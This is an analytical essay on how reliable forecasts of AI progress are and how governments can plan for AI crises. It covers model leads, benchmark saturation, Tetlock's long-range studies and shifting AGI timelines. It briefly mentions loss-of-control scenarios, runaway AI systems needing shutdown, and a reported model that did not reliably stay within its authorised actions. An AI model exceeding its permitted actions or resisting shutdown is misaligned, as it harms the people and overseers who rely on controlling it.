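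"Wait and see" is safe only when the government can respond faster than the damage develops. A ministry that builds a programme early and activates it later still needs a long horizon to decide what to build, but it can use current evidence to decide when to activate it.

### Preparing for a crisis without choosing its date

A government can also start from what it would need to be able to do in a crisis. Defence planners call this capability-based planning, and "capability" here means the government's, not an AI system's. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI.

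They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each, they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the outcome, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They want varied scenarios because planning for the most likely version of a threat can fail badly. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19.

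For each scenario, the researchers then rate every government capability, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. They ask whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

A government can apply whichever decision rule it prefers to the ratings. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only the scenarios in which a capability could change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use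 ranked first with 32%.

If the rankings hold up, a government could begin with coordination before anyone agrees on when a crisis is likely. But the evidence is very limited. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and calls the results illustrative. The method leaves out probabilities, but it still isn't neutral, because which capabilities look useful depends on the scenarios chosen. In an older American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

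Lead time matters when a government can't improvise a capability. For all but one of the 13 capabilities, the researchers concluded that governments would generally need to prepare in advance. The problem was worst for loss of control. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but couldn't improvise it. For cyberattacks the figure was 36%, because existing institutions could do more of what was needed.

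This kind of planning therefore depends less on when a crisis happens, but it still depends on how long preparation takes. Mengesha and colleagues write that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Their sources date from 2018 and 2021, so the practice may have changed. With a two-year cut-off, a government that needs three years to arrange the legal power and technical means to shut down a runaway AI system would start at least a year too late.

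## How quickly forecasts about particular AI models lose value

Several of the decisions above require looking at least seven years ahead, but a claim about a particular AI model rarely stays useful for even one year.

The earlier example was a forecast that model X will score 90% on test Y by March. Once the score is out, the forecast is useful only for judging whoever made it. Before March, the company might cancel model X, or researchers might find that many of the questions on test Y are faulty, and then few people would care about the forecast. Or a rival model might score 89% in December. Model X and test Y would still matter, but a forecaster who gave a 30% chance in November should now give a much higher one.

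Planners can fix an outdated estimate by asking the forecasters again, but they need a different question if the model or the test no longer matters.

### How long a model stays in the lead

The simplest claim about a particular model is that it is currently the best. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. The median lead in that period was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. Going by Epoch's scores and release dates, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days in late 2025.

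These figures give a rough idea of how long "this is the best model" stays true. Suppose that every leader has the same chance of losing its place each week, however long it has already led. Half of such statements would then be out of date after seven weeks, half of the rest after another seven, and so on:

> share still true after t weeks = (1/2)^(t/7)

After six months, or 26 weeks, about 8% would still be true. After a year, it would be about 0.6%.

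The constant rate doesn't fit the record very well. It implies that a quarter of leads, or about four of the 17, should have lasted longer than 98 days, and none did. So 8% is probably too high for a period like 2024 to 2026, when new leaders arrived more regularly than the formula assumes. But the formula also gives a lead as long as GPT-4's a chance of less than 1%, and GPT-4's lead came just before that period. If companies began releasing models much less often, leads would get longer again, and a calculation based on two years of frequent releases would underestimate their length.

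Some changes at the top are also too small to matter. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead on the index, with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch's own analysis of leads up to that month, GPT-5.5 Pro is still ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00. Two people who checked the index at slightly different times could therefore have correctly reported different leaders.

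The order has kept changing since then. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs a different index, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in early September. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, had taken first place.

Forecasts about particular models can lose value even before a scenario that relies on them is published. If each model held the lead for seven weeks, the lead would change about five times in the eight months that the Centre for Future Generations spent revising its scenarios.

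A claim about a company can last longer than one about its models. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to lead Epoch's index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost the lead in September 2024. If so, the claim that Anthropic didn't have the top model stayed true for about 21 months, while the model in first place kept changing.

### How long a test stays useful

Forecasters can avoid naming a model by asking for the best score that any model will reach on a given test. How long such a forecast stays useful then depends on how long the test distinguishes between good models. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress no longer shows.

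Some recent tests lasted less time than that. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch then declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from slightly different tests, though. The first was on the original 50 problems, which Epoch replaced in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Anyone forecasting the 2026 score in 2025 would have needed a rule for which set counted. The correction can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but it could easily determine whether a forecast such as 90% by a certain date came true.

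Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI systems scored 0.5% or less. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The foundation published a second score for Astra that same day, 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it remembers. The higher score used memory features that OpenAI had designed, while the lower one came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models. Whether the forecast "AI will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" has already come true therefore depends on which harness counts, a detail that few forecasters would have thought to specify in March.

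AI systems don't always do well on a test sooner than people expect. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions, includes one that AI would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%, from Gemini 3 Pro. This is a single enthusiastic prediction, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

A test can also lose its value before any model gets a top score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, was for a while one of the most quoted measures of AI's coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer served this purpose. The Decoder explains why in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that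 models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit also suggests that faulty test problems may partly explain one of the missed forecasts for 2025. The median respondent to a survey by the AI Digest website expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* casts doubt on this explanation, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. The audit suggests a higher rate, because 59.4% of 138 is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%, which is below the forecast of 88%.

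This can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Perhaps models sometimes passed a faulty check because they had seen the original solution in training. In that case, an even higher score would have been weaker evidence of their ability to program.

Companies can also discontinue the measure a question depends on. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high during 2025, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework it uses for these ratings, so nobody could score the forecast. Whether AI was becoming dangerously persuasive mattered as much as before, but the survey question depended on OpenAI's rating.

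### Releases that never came

A forecast about a named future model assumes that the company will release it. In 2026 at least two expected releases fell through.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). It kept updating the smaller Flash models, and on 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new top model, with restricted access at first. Anyone who had forecast Gemini 3.5 Pro's score would have had to discard the forecast, even if they were right about how capable Google's best model would be by autumn.

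OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved that too. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra exists, and OpenAI has tested it. A forecast that such a model would be available to the public in October would be wrong, but a forecast that some company would have built one by then could be right. A security official may care more about whether the model exists. A company planning to build a product on it would care about when it becomes available, and to forecast that, its managers would have had to predict the result of a safety test as well as the pace of technical progress.

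### Estimates that new evidence overtook

Numerical forecasts can become outdated within days even when the model, the test and the date all still matter. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% task horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

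On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for December and within 20 minutes of the experts'. The experts' forecast could still prove right if no later model does much better, and METR's estimates are too rough for a 20-minute gap to mean much. But the median expert had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours over eight months, and it rose by about 1.6 hours within three weeks.

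The panel also estimated when a model would reach 8 hours at the same success rate. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes less than one and a half doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates in the UK government's scenario report, that would take less than a year. The trend might slow down, but a planner who used the 2030 estimate today would be relying on a forecast whose starting point went out of date while the institute was still collecting answers.

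Forecasts from an earlier survey of the same panel became outdated even faster. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI had released that model on 11 December, nine days before the survey ended.

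The experts expected this progress to take five years, and it took a few weeks. Their forecast was clearly too low, but the result doesn't show that AI made five years of progress in a month, because the test was so small. It contained only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the institute's article, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the number that any model had ever solved.

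Skilled forecasters have the same trouble. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025. Early in 2026, when the longest 50% task horizon was about five hours, she forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15. She deliberately forecast above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. A month after making the forecast, she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). By February the record had reached 12 hours, half her forecast for December.

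One of her claims that named no model or test was holding up better. In *Hurtling through 2026*, published in the spring, she writes that AI agents are still clearly a long way from organising a typical wedding for 100 guests, including tasks such as finding a venue and keeping the seating chart. She thinks real projects of that size demand more reliability and judgment than AI has. This could change quickly too, but to overturn the claim, an AI agent would have to organise a real wedding successfully, not just score higher on a test.

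New evidence can also change a forecaster's estimates without changing their general views about AI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one researcher describes changing his mind about progress in software engineering. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% task horizon of years or even decades on programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. METR measured a horizon of only hours on its mix of tasks that same year, so a forecast of "the task horizon" is ambiguous without a stated set of tasks. He also nearly doubled his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, and called his guesses unstable.

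Some of the evidence that overturns a forecast already exists when people make the forecast, but only a few of those people know about it. In a comment on a review of forecasts about AI benchmarks, one participant wrote that he had not forecast on one question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outside forecasters were trying to predict a number that OpenAI had already measured. More forecasting skill can't solve this problem for officials who rely on public forecasts of the next few months, but access to the companies' test results might.

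### Which scored forecasts were too low

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a contest that began in August 2021, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. They predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%. Most of the difference came from one system, Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%.

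This result and the more recent ones look like this together:

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | Around the end of 2024 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (same survey) | Around the end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
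| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (same survey) | Around the end of 2024 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer use, end of 2025 (same survey) | Around the end of 2024 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity, end of 2025 (same survey) | Around the end of 2024 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | November and December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Far too low |
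| Longest 80% task horizon, end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | April and May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Not settled, probably too low |

Forecasts are more often too low than too high, and the low ones miss by much more, but the AI Digest survey shows that people can forecast some benchmarks quite well a year ahead. The survey probably did well partly because its respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030. Epoch AI thinks they were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

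They were also lucky with their timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that people who answered after the announcement were generally more optimistic. A forecast of 40% is much less impressive when the best score is already 24% than when it is 2%. In Steinhardt's contest, the big jump came after the forecasters had answered.

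Some of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench figure comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which roughly doubled the error of the forecast. The SWE-bench Verified score has the problems described above, but the respondents weren't the only ones to overestimate progress on that benchmark. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

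Respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts help explain why the forecasts were so low. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and said only that the test was hard. Others thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because these might bring unwelcome scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would report as well as what AI could do.

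Forecasters may improve with practice. Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the June 2023 results on MATH and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Both results fell well within his expected ranges, and Metaculus forecasts did slightly better than his. Hypermind forecasters' range for MATH included the result, but their MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year in a row. Steinhardt warns that two questions are very little evidence.

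In the first round of a large 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, as Steinhardt describes. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, and superforecasters especially, also underestimated progress on the MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. A good record in forecasting politics or economics doesn't seem to be enough to predict benchmark scores accurately when a single new system can multiply a score by seven.

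One-year forecasts about the wider world can be less accurate than those about AI models, as they were in the AI Digest survey. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Respondents also thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

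Accurate benchmark forecasts are also weak evidence about whose longer-term forecasts are right. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

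## How forecasting accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

People could check the last section's forecasts about models within a year or two. Very few researchers have checked forecasts over seven to twelve years, the horizons needed to plan a data centre or extra training places for future GPs. The best evidence on horizons that long comes from world politics, and it is somewhat more encouraging than planners often assume.

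### Scoring a probability forecast

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

> Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the candidate wins and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

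A forecaster can get a low score without skill when the events are rare. If one country in fifty acquires nuclear weapons over some period, a forecaster who says 0% for all fifty gets an average score of 0.02 without knowing anything about them. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a simple rule, such as always predicting the base rate (how often events of that kind happen).

### What people foresaw over 25 years

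The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as one between Russia and Ukraine.

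Tetlock and colleagues call these "slow-motion variables" because they seldom change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The researchers chose these variables to give forecasters a fair chance. Nobody in 1997 could have named the US president of 2022, but an expert might well have known which countries were trying to build nuclear weapons.

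| Forecast | Brier score from always giving the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The error grew by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders, so going from a 5-year to a 25-year horizon added about 0.04 for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. Across all three horizons, experts' error on nuclear weapons averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Experts did no better on borders, where they averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

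Some of the growth in error has little to do with the forecasters. A longer period gives more countries time to change, so the simple rule does worse too. It is therefore fairer to compare the experts' error with the rule's at each horizon. For nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about a third as large as the rule's at ten years and half as large at 25. For borders, it was about two-thirds as large at five and ten years, but about nine-tenths as large at 25. These comparisons are rough because they use rounded scores, but they suggest that forecasts on these topics remained good at ten years and were still somewhat informative at 25.

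The base rate was also harder to beat than it sounds, because the researchers calculated it from the eventual outcomes, so nobody could have known it in 1988 or 1997.

Experts gave the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years a 72% chance on average of doing so, and gave the others 9%. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One person wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

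Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders change. This is plausible, but they can't test it with only two topics.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study was a small side project, and its authors list many faults. Only four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and nine as border experts. The nuclear results also depend on very few events. Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both rounds, so the five positive outcomes at 25 years come from three countries.

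The probability scale was also coarse. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the researchers told people to answer zero if they thought a chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding makes little difference to the Brier score, but it hides whether someone thought an event had a 4% chance or none at all, a difference that can matter a great deal when the event is a disaster.

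The forecasters also spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions, and more time might have improved their answers. But a sceptic could say that the researchers asked easy questions about a calm period, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose questions that favoured the forecasters.

Their results on nuclear war show how a period without a catastrophe can mislead people about who forecasts well. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). Similarly, ten years without an AI catastrophe would improve the record of whoever had given it the lowest probability, whether or not that person understood the danger.

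### The claim that forecasts fail after five years

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* scored experts' forecasts mostly over one to five years, though people often cite it as proof that forecasts are useless beyond three to five years.

Tetlock helped spread this idea himself. He and Dan Gardner wrote in their 2015 book that the accuracy of expert predictions in Tetlock's research "declined toward chance five years out". Accuracy can decline toward chance without reaching it. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the line in a review for Open Philanthropy of how accurate forecasts over ten or more years have been, and he found the decline in Tetlock's 2005 book smaller than he had expected from the way people talk about it.

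In their 2024 article, Tetlock and colleagues write that the earlier project did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, and presented no data bearing directly on the question. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due when Tetlock published the book.

Over shorter periods, accuracy depends a lot on who is forecasting. Muehlhauser reports unpublished results from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50% about as often as chance would predict. Superforecasters did substantially better and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, though nobody in that project forecast far enough ahead to test this.

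Tetlock's book therefore doesn't justify stopping at five years. The newer study doesn't justify a rule of looking further ahead either, because nuclear weapons programmes take years and leave traces that experts can follow, while a single new AI system can suddenly raise a benchmark score to several times its previous level.

### Stretching a five-year estimate

When people extend a forecast to a longer period, they also tend to adjust the probability too little. If the chance of an event stays the same in every period, the chance that it happens at least once over several periods is:

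> chance over T periods = 1 − (1 − chance in one period)^T

If the chance of an event stays the same in each five-year period, a 10% chance over five years implies a 19% chance over ten years and 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared people's estimates with the probabilities implied this way. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more gave long-range estimates that were lower than implied. The nuclear experts' estimates came closest to the implied probabilities.

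Forecasters who move an exercise's target year from 2030 to 2035 can use the formula as a quick check on their probabilities, but it is accurate only if the yearly chance stays constant. The chance of a serious loss of control, for example, could rise each year as AI becomes more capable, and the formula would then give too low a probability.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser looked for lessons in the many long-range forecasts that people made in the 1960s and 1970s, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them.

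Mullins, who had worked on an earlier study of technology forecasts, was commissioned to check old predictions against what happened. Some of these predictions are clear. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, only a few per cent above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Another, from 1977, said that cars in the US would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

Other forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Another forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be.

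Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. For example, a 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins found two sources for the actual number of such cities, but neither gave a figure for 2000.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good record for forecasts made at 50% confidence but a poor one for forecasts made at 90%. Usually nobody recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary member of the public would have predicted, so it is hard to tell a skilled forecast from an easy one.

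Mullins avoided some of this by treating every prediction as a claim that an event would first happen in about a certain year. This allows a forecast to be judged approximately right, but it also leads to odd verdicts, since many of the original predictions weren't about first occurrences. Even Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Outcome-level statements about AI, such as the earlier one about a remote worker's tasks, can easily have the same problem. One remedy is to name judges in advance and forecast their verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar when it asks its experts whether most of their panel will agree that AGI exists. The question then has an answer, though it depends on the judges as well as on AI.

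### How far AI timelines have moved

Nobody can yet score long-range forecasts about AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived under most forecasters' definitions. But several groups have asked the same question more than once, and the answers have changed a lot.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked 2,778 AI researchers almost the same questions as its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In a little over a year, the median date for a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, reducing the expected wait from 38 years to 24. The median date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

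The wording can't explain much of this, but the choice of respondents might, because the 2023 survey reached far more people. The release of ChatGPT, a few months after the first survey, is another likely cause. Whatever the reason, the two medians are 13 years apart, so at least one of them must be more than six years off.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task (AI Impacts) | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
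| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | 2164, in 2022 | 2116, in 2023 |
| AGI (Metaculus) | About 2070, in 2020 | October 2032, in July 2026 |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029, around the start of 2026 | Mid-2028, in April 2026 |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | Early 2032, around the start of 2026 | Mid-2030, in April 2026 |

The Metaculus median has been much steadier recently, and was already about 2033 in early 2026. But a steady median only means forecasters have stopped changing their minds, and they could all be wrong.

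The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in spring 2026, nearly two decades later than Metaculus. Their question was harder, since it required AI to outdo most top professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical. Their date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than an even chance.

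Forecasters who expect AGI very soon have revised their dates in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The size of that change is uncertain. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says that news reports about its revisions contained substantial errors. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's co-author says the scenario gave the timeline they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. Comparing the scenario's most likely year with a later median could make the revision look larger than it was.

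In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" about a year and a half earlier, only three months after his previous estimate. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

Part of the change came from new data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for task horizons from five and a half months to four. But he also lowered his requirement for the milestone from an 80% task horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings, so at a constant four months per doubling, this judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

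A more recent revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives forecasts that hold only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable way to separate technology from politics. But if governments or companies deliberately slow development, the condition fails, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

### What the drift says about accuracy

When forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the earlier ones probably reacted too slowly to the evidence. The latest ones could still be wrong, since forecasters may have been too cautious in 2022 and too excited in 2026. Until the outcomes are known, nobody can tell whether this happened or the forecasts steadily improved.

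A few long-range forecasts will soon resolve, but they will provide little evidence of forecasters' skill. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. If that doesn't happen, the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Somebody who had said 1% would score 0.0001, but one question isn't enough to show which of them understood AI better.

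Sarma and colleagues cite a discouraging analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. They rate specific dates as a weak signal but the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust one, because it appears across several methods. These ratings concern how consistent and independent the signals are, so even a robust signal could be wrong.

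Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip companies planned around. Expectations of early AGI could attract investment that speeds it up, or lead to regulation that slows it down. People have much more time to react to a ten-year forecast than to a one-year forecast, which is another reason to expect long-range forecasts to be less accurate.

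A median date for AGI is therefore a poor basis for choosing a target year. A ministry that set its horizon by the 2022 survey would have had to move it by 13 years after the next survey, even though the lead time of its own decision had not changed.

### Whether a scenario set can be wrong

Critics object that scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong, though such scenarios might look like the honest alternative if nobody can score long-range forecasts of AI. The writers can claim foresight if 2030 resembles one of their scenarios, and otherwise say they never meant to predict anything.

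This objection is strongest where it concerns learning. After 2030, nobody will be able to give the UK government's five scenarios a Brier score. The scenarios overlap, so readers will probably recognise pieces of several in what happened. Without a score, the government can't find out whether its method or choice of experts was any good. Muehlhauser had the same problem with forecasts from the 1960s.

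A set of scenarios can turn out wrong by leaving out what happens. If AI had stopped improving in 2026, for example, all five UK scenarios would be wrong about 2030. An extremely wide range could avoid this, but a set that includes nearly everything gives planners little idea of what to prepare for. Readers can judge both how wide the range was and whether it included the outcome.

A dated narrative such as *AI 2027* makes more checkable claims, and almost all such narratives will be wrong somewhere. If a story contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to give the most likely answer on the main points, then had to add details they thought unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI system would have. It would be unfair to dismiss the whole scenario over one such detail.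 Its overall speed is a better test, and the AI Futures Project's latest estimate is that events are moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

Defenders of scenarios without probabilities reply that these scenarios are meant to test plans, as in the defence planning that Sarma and colleagues take as their model. On this view, a scenario should be judged by whether it revealed a weakness in the plan and whether somebody fixed it, not by whether it came true.

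This is a good defence when preparation is cheap compared with the possible damage. Suppose a retraining programme costs £20 million to prepare and would save £400 million if AI caused mass unemployment. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of mass unemployment is above a certain level:

> break-even chance = cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%

Officials whose estimates range from 10% to 50% can all support the programme without agreeing on a number. But if it costs £120 million, the break-even chance is 30%, so whether the programme makes sense depends on whose estimate is right. A scenario set can't help them choose in that case. They need a probability, even a rough one, or they will use one without admitting it.

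The same applies when a ministry can afford to prepare for only two of five scenarios. Its choice implies a view about which scenarios are likely or would do the most harm. Planners with a limited budget can't ignore probabilities, though Sarma and colleagues are right that they needn't wait for a consensus on them.

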